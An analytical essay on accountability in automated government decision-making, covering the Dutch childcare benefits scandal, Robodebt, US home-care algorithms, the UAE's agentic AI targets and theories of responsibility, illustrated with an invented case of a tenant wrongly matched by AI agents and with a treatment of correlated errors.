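Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) found in *Automated Discretion* that Dutch agencies had linked their systems into chains. When parents register a birth, the municipality sends their data to the Social Insurance Bank, whose software prepares a child benefit application that the parents only have to check. A computer decided 77% of these applications in 2014. The result then goes to another agency, whose computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement.

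The income tax chain is larger. Software decides about 90% of 11 million returns a year, which leaves roughly 1.1 million for officials. Each decision also sets the person's official income, which other agencies use to work out means-tested benefits. About 3.5 million more people pay tax through their wages and don't have to file a return, so software records their income directly. An employer's payroll error could therefore reduce someone's benefits before any official has looked at the income or the benefit amount.

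Mistakes are hard to undo in such a chain. The law often lets an agency backdate a correction, but the computer systems sometimes can't. If an agency records a decision as a two-digit code and later withdraws the decision, staff may be unable to delete the code and can only add a note that it is wrong. The next agency's software may not process the note.

The rules were also hard to inspect. Both systems had grown over many years, and even IT specialists couldn't separate the decision rules from the rest of the program. People can inspect a coded rule only if the agency keeps the code readable.

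Zouridis and colleagues also revise the earlier account of who holds discretion. In 2002, discretion seemed to lie mainly with the designers of a few large systems. By 2020, small teams of programmers were constantly proposing changes. The CJIB gave one such team its own building, away from the main operation, and let it develop its own ideas. Managers still had to approve each change, but the programmers largely determined which changes managers could choose from.

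Data analysts have also become influential, because the patterns they find that suggest fraud or error help determine which tax returns an official sees. An official may have complete freedom to judge a file but no say in whose files are selected for review.

Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), whom Zouridis and colleagues cite, found that officials in system-level agencies still interpret rules and make choices, but that the technology conceals this discretion. A clerk who wants to help an applicant, for example, can enter the facts in the terms most likely to result in approval.

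Zouridis and colleagues write that automation has made large agencies faster and fairer, and that officials' personal prejudices no longer affect who gets benefits, but they don't measure either improvement. One of the agencies they studied, the Dutch tax administration, was already at the centre of a scandal over benefits and discrimination.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The tax administration also paid childcare benefit, and its treatment of parents led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. The fraud accusations had come years earlier, and people made most of the decisions that ruined families. A parliamentary committee set out much of this history in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. In an April 2026 commentary, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh misdate the accusations to 2021 and write that a self-learning system wrongly accused roughly 35,000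 families.

The administration first paid parents an advance based on their own estimates and checked the details later, so even honest parents could end up owing money.

In the next stage, selection, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score from 2013 onwards, and officials examined those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used Dutch nationality as an indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials weren't told why the model considered a file risky. Other cases came from fraud investigators rather than software. When investigators suspected a childminding agency, they also stopped payments to parents who used it, without establishing that each parent had done something wrong.

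The third stage, the demand for repayment, did the most damage. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. Suppose a mother received €10,000 for the year and should have contributed €1,500, but had proof of only €1,400. The administration could demand the whole €10,000 back over the missing €100. Officials also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which made them ineligible for an ordinary repayment plan.

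The all-or-nothing rule came from a strict law and its interpretation, not from the risk model. Parliament passed the law without a hardship clause, the administration interpreted it in the harshest way, and the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld that interpretation until October 2019. The court then adopted a more proportionate interpretation without any change in the law, so it could have done so earlier.

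The model affected which families officials applied the rule to. Suppose a tenth of the families officials check lose everything because of missing paperwork. If the model selects 5% of Dutch families and 10% of foreign ones, foreign families are twice as likely to lose everything, even if both groups make the same mistakes and officials treat every selected file alike.

Officials reviewed files and signed demands throughout this case, so it was not simply a machine replacing a person. The parents lacked an official who was willing and able to reclaim only a small sum for a small mistake.

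In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, warned in a memo that the agency had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside. That August, the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 families, but he couldn't order the agency to pay.

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh add that more than 2,000 children went into state care. That number alone doesn't show how many would otherwise have stayed at home, since families in financial trouble often have other problems too.

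### Robodebt

The human check that disappeared is much easier to identify in Australia, where the government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments from 2015 to 2019. When the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023.

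Welfare recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had their employers' figures for the whole year. Software had long compared the two. When they differed, an officer at the Department of Human Services investigated and could ask the employer for payslips before deciding whether the person owed anything.

Under Robodebt, officers no longer investigated the difference. Recipients were asked to explain it instead, sometimes several years later. If they didn't reply, or no longer had the payslips, the program spread their annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

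Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing for the other half and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100. The program averages her income over the year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight, so the program bills her A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

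An officer with her payslips would have seen this immediately. Staff had sometimes averaged people's income before, but Robodebt made it routine. The department went from about 20,000 investigations a year to as many as 20,000 letters a week.

The software worked as designed, but the policy was flawed, and some officials knew this before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law, which based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. The proposal that reached the cabinet in 2015 did not mention this problem. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies.

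The appeals system didn't stop the scheme either. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging income couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal his decisions, but it kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so most recipients couldn't know that others had won.

The government abandoned the method in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that using it was unlawful. By then, many people had paid money they didn't owe. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh recall mothers' testimony that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

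A compliance officer could have prevented any one of these debts by obtaining the payslips. But only senior officials or ministers could have stopped the scheme, and they had a financial reason to keep it because the government had already included the expected savings in its budget.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Before 2016, a nurse in Arkansas visited a disabled person at home and used her judgement to set the weekly hours of help the state would pay for. From 2016, the nurse still visited, but she recorded answers to a long questionnaire, and software used some of them to put the person in a category with a fixed number of hours. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh say that Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms, although in Arkansas the software took over only the decision about hours.

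The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. This 43% cut is within the 20–50% range that Ramos and Stojmenova Duh give for the two states. The nurse could see what Dobbs needed, but she now only handled the case and no longer decided the hours.

Officials had chosen a system in which a person's category determined their hours of care and nurses couldn't make exceptions, so some people would have lost care even if the software had worked perfectly. The company that built the software had also made mistakes in how the program handled diabetes and cerebral palsy, which came to light during a lawsuit by Legal Aid of Arkansas.

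State courts blocked the system on narrower grounds, with a judge ruling in 2018 that the agency had adopted it without giving the public proper notice. Such notice might have brought objections from nurses and patients before the cuts took effect. The ruling did not prohibit the use of an algorithm to set someone's hours.

In Idaho, an assessor recorded the needs of each adult with developmental disabilities, and a formula turned them into an annual budget. When people asked why their budgets had fallen, the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. After a court ordered disclosure, the plaintiffs learned that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records while building the formula because the data were so poor.

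A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process, the constitutional requirement that the state use fair procedures before it takes something away. The state's analysts were well placed to prevent the harm because they knew how much data they had discarded, which patients and their families couldn't have known until the court case.

### Automatic enrolment in Louisiana

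Matching data between agencies can also give people help they would otherwise miss. In February 2010, Louisiana compared its food assistance records with its records for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It found more than 10,000 eligible children without coverage, enrolled them automatically and sent their families insurance cards. Parents agreed to the coverage by using the card.

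The state later stopped enrolling children automatically and required parents to tick a box on the food assistance form. An evaluation by Mathematica and the Urban Institute for the federal government found that enrolment through this route then fell by 62%.

Louisiana's program reused a decision that a caseworker had already made when checking the family's income for food assistance. Its mistakes were also less dangerous than Robodebt's. If it enrolled the wrong child, the public might pay for insurance that the family didn't need, but nobody received a bill. Many people in both schemes didn't respond to a letter. In Louisiana they could still use the card later, but under Robodebt their silence could be treated as grounds for a debt.

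The Dutch child benefit system has a similar advantage, since a family's payment rises automatically after another birth. Automation seems safer when it gives people something they are clearly entitled to than when it takes something away based on a guess.

### The United Arab Emirates

Governments are starting to use AI agents for this kind of work. *Governing with agentic AI* reports that nearly all OECD governments have adopted AI in some form, and warns that the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it.

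The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious target. In April 2026, it announced it would move 50% of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes the prime minister as saying this would be for "autonomous execution and decision-making". He also said the government would judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopted the technology.

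Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan reckless. They argue that each earlier scandal involved one system in one agency, whereas this plan could put many agents in charge of half a government's services. Because each agent's decision builds on the one before, the cause may be impossible to trace by the time anyone notices the harm. They give the example of a mother whose childcare benefit stops after an agent flags her bank activity, and whose appeal goes from one automated system to another while her rent falls due.

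The UAE's steps so far have been more modest. In May, the cabinet chose the first services to convert, told each ministry to set up a team and began a programme to train 80,000 employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Two days later, the government launched its first agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes tools that mostly assist staff, such as a customer service agent that helps employees find information faster.

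Officials have also changed how they describe the aim. In Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the project, says that agentic AI "does not replace people". His ministry plans to convert 75% of its operations, services and specialised functions to agentic AI. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that by November the cabinet's official strategy referred to "models supported by Agentic AI", a looser phrase than autonomous decision-making.

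Many of the services already running belong to individual emirates, not the federal government. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform automatically renews some licences and medical appointments and processes 95% of requests "using AI", which could mean anything from reading a form to deciding the outcome. In July, Ajman announced its first trade licence renewal by agentic AI. Most of these tasks are simple, and the customer usually wants the request approved.

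The number of converted services can be misleading. Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had turned 16 of its 21 services into autonomous, AI-enhanced ones in under 90 days, but 13 of those 16 use the same framework for reconciling payments, so one piece of software accounts for much of the progress.

The federal target has the same weakness. A ministry with ten services could reach 50% by letting agents send reminders in five minor ones, while people still made every consequential decision. Another ministry with ten services could convert only the one that handles most of its cases and report 10%, even though agents now made nine-tenths of its decisions.

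Agencies will also help measure their own progress. Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations to be powered by* describes a self-assessment that uses technical and operational criteria to determine which systems count as agentic. A minister whose performance review depends on rapid adoption has an incentive to apply those criteria loosely.

Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* quotes Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, who thinks the target is achievable if it includes services where AI only assists. He is more doubtful about autonomous decisions in complex areas.

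Much of the federal project is unfinished. The government opened a laboratory for testing services in October, and 17 technology partners joined its shared platform in November, as Gokulan (2026) reports in *UAE's next AI leap*. Mira, an assistant for using federal services, is due in March 2027. The strategy approved in November aims to halve the time government operations take and to improve the accuracy and quality of their results by 90%. The accuracy target is welcome but hard to judge without knowing how many mistakes the government makes now.

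### The US General Services Administration

The US General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and manages buildings for other federal agencies. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* reports that the GSA announced a plan in April 2026 to automate 1 million work hours a year, after losing nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024.

A full-time federal employee is paid for about 2,080 hours a year, including leave, so a million hours equals about 480 jobs. If the GSA started with roughly 12,000 employees, a 40% cut would remove about 4,800. The automation would then replace only a tenth of the lost working time. The remaining staff would have to work faster, or the agency would have to pay contractors or stop doing some of the work.

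The agency has introduced some of the tools it would need. It gave its own employees a chatbot in March 2025 and opened a platform called USAi to other federal agencies that August. But access to a chatbot doesn't mean a task no longer needs a person, and the million hours are still a target.

The GSA's decisions mainly affect suppliers and other agencies, so its cuts are less likely than Robodebt to leave a family without money. But cutting staff first makes any failure harder to repair. If the software is worse at checking contracts than the people who left, managers will have to recruit and train replacements before people can do the work again.

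## Who answers when a chain of systems decides

Accountability has several parts, and an organisation can satisfy some of them while another is missing. For example, the tribunal member who rejected Robodebt's averaging could judge the method but had no power to stop its use.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain itself to the forum, be questioned and judged, and face consequences. Publishing data isn't enough, because nobody has to examine it. Formal punishment isn't essential, since many ombudsmen can't punish anyone but are still very effective at getting people redress.

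*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies these parts to a task that someone delegates to AI and adds a final step, updating the system. Without that step, a forum could punish a mistake and the same software could repeat it the next day.

When one official refuses a claim, she knows her reasons, and a superior can question or overrule her. Adding layers of automated systems probably damages the explanation first. Each organisation in the chain can describe its own stage, but an appeals body needs to know how the stages together produced the refusal. Suppose five organisations are involved, and each independently has an 80% chance of having kept the relevant record and being willing to share it. The appeals body would then get the full explanation only about a third of the time.

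Judgement then becomes harder, because every organisation may have met its own standard. The consequences tend to fall on whoever the forum has authority over, which may be the agency or a member of its staff, but not the agency's suppliers.

### A cancelled allowance

In this invented example, a housing agency wants to stop paying tenants who earn too much. It buys employment records from a data vendor. It also buys a model that estimates whether two records belong to the same person. An AI agent runs the monthly review, and a clerk signs the letters.

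The vendor's records include a well-paid engineer with the same name and birth date as Marta, a tenant who works part-time in a bakery. The model gives a 93% chance that they are the same person. The agency has set the threshold at 90%, so its agent treats the engineer's job as Marta's. It then asks a second agent, run by an outside contractor, to confirm her income. The second agent searches the same vendor's records, finds the same job and reports the income as confirmed.

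The clerk has 400 letters to sign in a seven-hour day, which gives her about a minute for each. Her screen shows that two checks agree on Marta's case, so she signs the letter, and Marta loses €400 a month.

Writers have described what goes wrong in such cases in at least five ways, which people often run together.

### Many hands

Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The problem is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the usual solutions, blaming the person at the top or the whole group, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether compulsion or ignorance excused them.

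A case involves the problem of many hands if an investigator with a complete record of what everyone did and knew could still fairly assign far less blame than the harm warrants. If the record would let her assign enough blame, the only difficulty was a lack of information.

A complete record would settle much of Marta's case. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson points out that it helps to describe a failure more specifically. Perhaps nobody caused all the damage from an oil spill, but someone neglected the usual precautions when drilling the well. Nobody set out to make Marta poor either, but someone approved a second check that used the same records as the first. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems, because competent managers should expect common kinds of mistakes even when they can't foresee a particular one.

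Braham and van Hees argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that people are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle when several people act together.

Thompson accepts that some harms are larger than all the individual blame combined. For those, he would make named people responsible for monitoring how the organisation works, so that if they ignore a defect, everyone knows whom to blame. He admits the irony of involving still more people. His approach also requires investigators to name people. He criticises the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for resorting to phrases such as "information was not shared", which don't show whose job needs to change.

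### Nissenbaum's barriers

In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. She and three colleagues revisit the essay in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. The first barrier is the problem of many hands. The second is the habit of treating errors as inevitable "bugs". The third is blaming the computer, which she compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The fourth is that software companies own their products but use their terms of service to avoid liability for them.

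Nissenbaum claims that people who deserve blame don't step forward, either because they are puzzled about who is at fault or because they don't want to. The barriers come from how companies make and sell software and how institutions use it, so better practices should weaken them. Suppose Marta's vendor had to record where each entry came from and compensate anyone it confused with someone else. If that were enough to make somebody answer for the mistake, it would show that one of Nissenbaum's barriers had been preventing it.

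Machine learning makes the "bug" excuse more plausible. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* gives the example of a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can say that any mistake is among the 6% they expected. The developer of the matching model can say the same about Marta. If its percentages are right, about 70 of every 1,000 tenants with her score are not the person in the other record. This is a reasonable defence for the developer, which disclosed the uncertainty, but a poor one for the agency, which knew about it and cancelled her allowance without phoning her.

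### The responsibility gap

Matthias goes further in *The responsibility gap* (2004), arguing that the manufacturers and operators of machines that learn can't, even in principle, predict how the machines will behave, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for what the machines do.

A responsibility gap could arise even with only one developer. She might be careful and have no contracts that shift responsibility to others, but if her machine keeps learning after she releases it, it could do harm that she could neither predict nor control.

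Marta's case doesn't meet that condition. The agency could have predicted that some honest tenants would lose their money, even if it couldn't have known that Marta would be one of them. Matthias's argument would apply better if the second agent had invented a way of confirming incomes that nobody had reason to expect. Even then, someone chose to let it act on people's rent money unchecked. Matthias says that giving up such machines isn't realistic, but a housing agency that decided cases by hand for decades can at least postpone using one.

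Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the gap was "widening into a responsibility abyss". The newspaper asked whether the gap is such a big problem. One reason to doubt that it is is that compensation doesn't have to depend on moral blame. A law could make the agency repay Marta even if nobody had behaved badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with legal liability, but it also warns that concentrating on who pays can obscure other aspects of responsibility, such as the duty to answer for what happened.

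### Crumple zones and sinks

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the companies behind it. One of her cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots failed to recover control, and public attention focused on their mistakes.

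A moral crumple zone requires someone who is visibly in charge but has little real control. If the agency disciplines Marta's clerk for carelessness, the clerk fits this description. Blaming her would be much fairer if she had twenty minutes for each file, could see the two job records and had permission to hold back a letter. Elish is therefore concerned about people blaming the wrong person, whereas Matthias worries that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed.

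Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, introduced the term "accountability sink" in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). An organisation creates one when it hands a decision to a rule or procedure and leaves the people affected with no way to reach anyone who could change it. For example, a passenger whose flight is cancelled can shout at the airline employee at the gate, but the employee can't reinstate the flight.

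A chain of systems can make a decision without a computer. Davies discusses a 1999 incident in which airline staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder because the animals had arrived without the right papers.

One can find an accountability sink by following a complaint. The clerk tells Marta that she can't reopen a confirmed case and gives her the contractor's number. The contractor says its agent only reports what the vendor's records contain, and the vendor will talk only to its customers. Even if everyone knew the agency's director was responsible because he chose the 90% threshold, Marta would still have no way to reach him.

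### Who could put Marta's case right

| Party | What it could explain | What it could fix | Likely blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Why it chose the threshold and didn't phone tenants | Marta's allowance and the rule for everyone else | High if the case reaches a court or newspaper |
| Data vendor | Where the job record came from | The missing details that would separate the two women | Low, because Marta isn't its customer |
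| Model developer | How the model compares records and how often it is wrong | The model | Low if the error rate is as promised |
| The agency's AI agent | Only what its log contains | Nothing without permission from the agency | Convenient, as a "system error" |
| Contractor running the second agent | Which records its agent searched | The way its agent confirms an income | Low unless someone examines the second check |
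| Clerk | That two checks agreed | At most, one letter | High inside the agency, because she signed |

The agency can fix more than anyone else, but it can't fully explain the decision without other organisations. The clerk risks the most blame relative to what she can change.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with many hands. It can hold the organisation itself to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for the whole group, or judge each person by their own contribution.

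Holding the organisation to account suits Marta best at first, because a court can order the agency to pay her without working out which employee made which mistake. Holding top managers responsible first works inside the agency, where they can question their subordinates, but they can't discipline a vendor's engineers. Holding any member responsible for the whole would make the clerk as answerable as the director, which Bovens considers hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt. Judging each person on their own conduct is the fairest approach, but it needs the most evidence.

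Thompson warns against stopping once the organisation has paid. If the forum holds only the organisation responsible, it treats the director, the clerk and everyone else as equally guilty or equally innocent. The person who approved the useless second check then has little reason to be more careful next time.

### When one AI agent instructs another

Delegation doesn't have to weaken accountability. Bovens describes how voters delegate to a parliament, which delegates to ministers, who delegate to civil servants. Accountability runs back along the same chain. A minister questions her officials and then answers to parliament, so in Bovens's terms she is a forum for her officials and an actor before parliament.

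The agency's AI agent is in a similar position between the agency and the second agent, but it can perform only part of the minister's role. It can ask the second agent for evidence and reject a bad answer if its designers have told it to. The designers of Marta's chain told it to ask only whether her income was confirmed. A fine or a dismissal also has no effect on software, so any real consequence has to reach the people who run it.

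*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that AI agents can now take consequential actions faster than society can assign responsibility or repair the harm. It gives three reasons: nobody controls every link in the chain, agents act before people can intervene, and the law still expects a human to make decisions one after another. It adds that the EU has delayed meaningful enforcement of its AI Act until 2027–2028 and withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability.

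They also object to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a new instruction at every step, but Kant used it for a rational being who adopts moral principles of its own. When a company says its agent acted autonomously, the word can suggest that the agent was morally responsible, which draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and put it to work. This is a more sophisticated form of Nissenbaum's third barrier, blaming the computer.

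Medsker and Virmani's term for the result, "vacuum," sounds too strong given their own argument. If human choices lie behind everything an agent does, there are people to hold responsible, but it is difficult to find them and make them answer for those choices, as in Marta's chain.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep track of those people. Existing standards for logging in to websites would be extended so that an agent carries a credential showing who authorised it and what it may do. An investigator could then find that the request to confirm Marta's income came from the housing agency. The credential wouldn't show that both checks used the same record, so the investigator would also need a log of what each agent looked up.

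Even a complete log provides only information. Kun observes that work on accountable AI usually focuses on requests for information and the responses to them, and often leaves out discussion. Marta needs to be able to say she has never been an engineer and get a reply from someone.

### The case for one written rule

An office full of people can be even harder to hold to account than an automated chain like Marta's. If seventy officials each read a rule in their own way, a successful appeal against one may not change what the other sixty-nine do.

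Coglianese (2021) argues in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that responsible automation could fulfil the aims of American administrative law better than officials do. Much of that law exists to control officials' discretion. When an agency relies on thousands of people, some drift from what the legislature wanted, and others neglect their work or serve their own interests. Using an algorithm instead removes motives such as protecting a career or friends. Its designers must also state its objective precisely enough to express in mathematics, which could push legislators to write clearer laws.

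Human decisions can vary enormously. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of the fifteen most active judges in one office that heard appeals over disability benefits. Some approved fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%. Unless their claimants differed greatly, the choice of judge mattered more than it should have.

Software is also easier to test than an official. Kun describes how researchers look for discrimination by sending pairs of people who differ in only one respect, such as ethnicity, to the same landlord. An auditor with access to benefits software can submit one application thousands of times, changing one fact each time. An official would soon notice the repeated file, and might decide the same case differently on another occasion. If the auditor finds a fault in the software, one correction applies to every future case.

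An agency may not have to explain every calculation, either. Coglianese compares an algorithm to a thermometer. An inspector who penalises a company for storing food too warm doesn't have to explain how the thermometer works, only show that it gives accurate readings. Similarly, an agency could state what its algorithm is for and show that it meets that aim at least as well as the previous process did.

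In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) thinks AI could also make the rest of government easier to understand. He wants a more "scrutable" state, in which outsiders can follow the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. Existing safeguards can make decisions harder to follow. Revising one number in the US limits on fine-particle pollution took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page introduction to the rule. AI could help judges, legislators and citizens search such a record and find the assumptions that matter.

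Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each AI system they use in a decision. A significant change to the model would require a new legal process, just as a change to a written rule can. Courts would then defer to an agency because it had audited its systems properly, not because of its expertise. One audit can cover many decisions, so the work of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. This matters because federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

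Putting fewer people in charge can make responsibility clearer too. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. Caputo says this makes it easier for the public to see who is responsible, although he objects to the loss of independent expertise. By the same reasoning, a single official who must answer for the housing agency's threshold may be more accountable than seventy unsupervised ones.

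### Policy choices that look technical

These benefits depend partly on agencies giving their real reasons. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) doubts that they will, because if officials' incentives stay the same, AI may simply help them write better justifications for decisions they have already made. Marta could receive three polished paragraphs about her income that never mention the uncertain match. In a reply published with Broughel's essay, Caputo says that Congress, the courts and the public could use powerful AI to check decisions for themselves, but he agrees that legal reforms are probably necessary.

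A deeper objection, which applies even to honest agencies, is that software often requires someone to settle a question of values by choosing a number that can look like a technical setting.

Suppose the agency reviews 10,000 tenants, 200 of whom have well-paid jobs they haven't declared. At a threshold of 90%, the program cancels 100 allowances, 95 correctly and 5 wrongly. At 60%, it cancels 180, 155 correctly and 25 wrongly. With the lower threshold, the program catches 60 more people with undeclared jobs, but 20 more honest tenants lose their rent money.

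An engineer might recommend 60% because it makes the program more accurate. Total mistakes, including missed undeclared jobs, fall from 110 to 70, so accuracy rises from 98.9% to 99.3%. But accuracy counts a missed job and a wrongly cancelled allowance equally. Anyone who thinks taking rent money from an honest tenant is four times worse than missing an undeclared job would keep the threshold at 90%. Someone with political authority should make that choice, but a report that gives only the accuracy figures hides the need for it.

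The choice of what information to collect also matters. The American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2023) points out that a program can't use a kind of information it has no way to receive. If the form has no place for Marta to say that the engineer is someone else, her explanation can't affect the result. The blog adds that the promise to remove human bias is often false, because many systems learn from biased past decisions.

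This limits the comparison with a thermometer. People agree about what temperature is but disagree about how many honest tenants an agency may harm to catch a dishonest one. A validation test can show that a program meets its objective without showing that the objective was right. It also measures the program's overall performance, so Marta can't learn from it whether her case is one of the mistakes. Coglianese's argument depends on the designers being accountable, so it can't by itself establish that they are.

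Still, officials make the same trade-off when they decide how much evidence they need to cancel an allowance, and they rarely write it down. An auditor can find a 60% threshold in a program and ask who approved it, but has no such number to look for when seventy officials each cancel allowances on a hunch.

Defenders of written rules are therefore right when the law has settled the value judgments, the facts are reliable and outsiders can test the program that is actually running. Paying child benefit after a registered birth comes close to meeting these conditions. Critics are right when a supplier or engineer has settled a disputed question that legislators never considered, or when important facts differ from person to person in ways the program can't record. In those cases a human decision is easier to challenge, provided the person making it has the time and authority to listen.

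A written rule is easy to audit only if outsiders can see it. It took a court order for them to see Idaho's care-budget formula. Marta's agency can look up its own threshold at any time, but it needs a contract that gives it access to the contractor's records to find out how the second agent confirmed her income.

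## One rule in place of many judgements

The housing agency's second check on Marta's income was bound to repeat the first one's mistake, because both searched the same vendor's records. Errors are correlated when decision-makers get the same cases wrong because they share a rule, a model or data. Correlated errors can make a system much more dangerous without lowering its average accuracy.

### The same average with a different risk

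Suppose an office makes 1,000 decisions, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. On average 50 will be wrong, but the actual number can stray a long way from 50 if the mistakes tend to happen together. The variance of the share of wrong decisions is

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*,

where *p* is the probability that any one decision is wrong, *n* is the number of decisions, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two of them. If errors are independent, ρ is 0. If the decisions are all right or all wrong together, ρ is 1. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which measures how far the share typically lies from its average.

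Each decision adds a little variance to the total error, and each pair of decisions adds more if their errors tend to coincide. A thousand decisions make 499,500 pairs, so even a weak correlation has a large effect.

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation of the share that is wrong | Equivalent number of independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 percentage points | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 points | 91 |
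| 0.1 | 6.9 points | 10 |
| 1 | 22 points | 1 |

The last column is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), a measure that *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) derives from work on voting by Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992). *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes that the variance never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)ρ, however large *n* becomes. At a correlation of 0.1, an office that made a million decisions would still have a standard deviation of 6.9 points.

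If the errors are independent, the office will nearly always make between 36 and 64 mistakes in its 1,000 cases. If they are identical, it has a 95% chance of making no mistakes and a 5% chance of getting every case wrong. An appeals team that can handle 100 cases would cope easily with the independent errors but would be overwhelmed if all 1,000 cases were wrong. Market crashes and mass wrongful debts such as Robodebt's are failures of this second kind.

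The formula applies to unforeseen faults, such as a bad software update or a misread statute. A model with a steady, well-measured error rate of 5% will get about 50 of every 1,000 cases wrong, so the number of errors won't jump. But it may be wrong about the same people everywhere they encounter it.

Suppose each of ten lenders refuses a creditworthy applicant with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all ten refuse her with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they share a model, all ten refuse her with probability 0.2. The average number of wrong refusals is two in both cases, so a regulator who looked at each lender's error rate separately would see no difference.

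Extra safety checks add less protection when they miss the same errors. Three checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 0.1% if they are independent, but 10% if they are identical, as when an organisation runs the same model three times.

### Two signatures or one

Adding independent checks doesn't improve every kind of decision, because a check that can stop a mistake can also stop something good. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways to organize people who judge projects and sometimes err. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every official approves it, while in a polyarchy one official's approval is enough.

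Let *p* now stand for the probability that one official approves a project, and suppose two officials judge independently. A hierarchy approves the project with probability *p*². A polyarchy approves it if the first official says yes, or if the first says no and the second says yes, so the probability is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p* = *p*(2 − *p*). In the table, each official approves 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones.

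| Arrangement | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 20% |
| Hierarchy of two | 81% | 4% |
| Polyarchy of two | 99% | 36% |

Which is better depends on the mix of good and bad projects. With 100 good ones and 100 bad ones, the hierarchy makes 23 mistakes and the polyarchy 37. With 300 good ones and 100 bad ones, the hierarchy makes 61 and the polyarchy 39. It also depends on which kind of mistake is worse. A hospital would probably want two signatures before removing a kidney, while a food bank might let any volunteer hand out a parcel.

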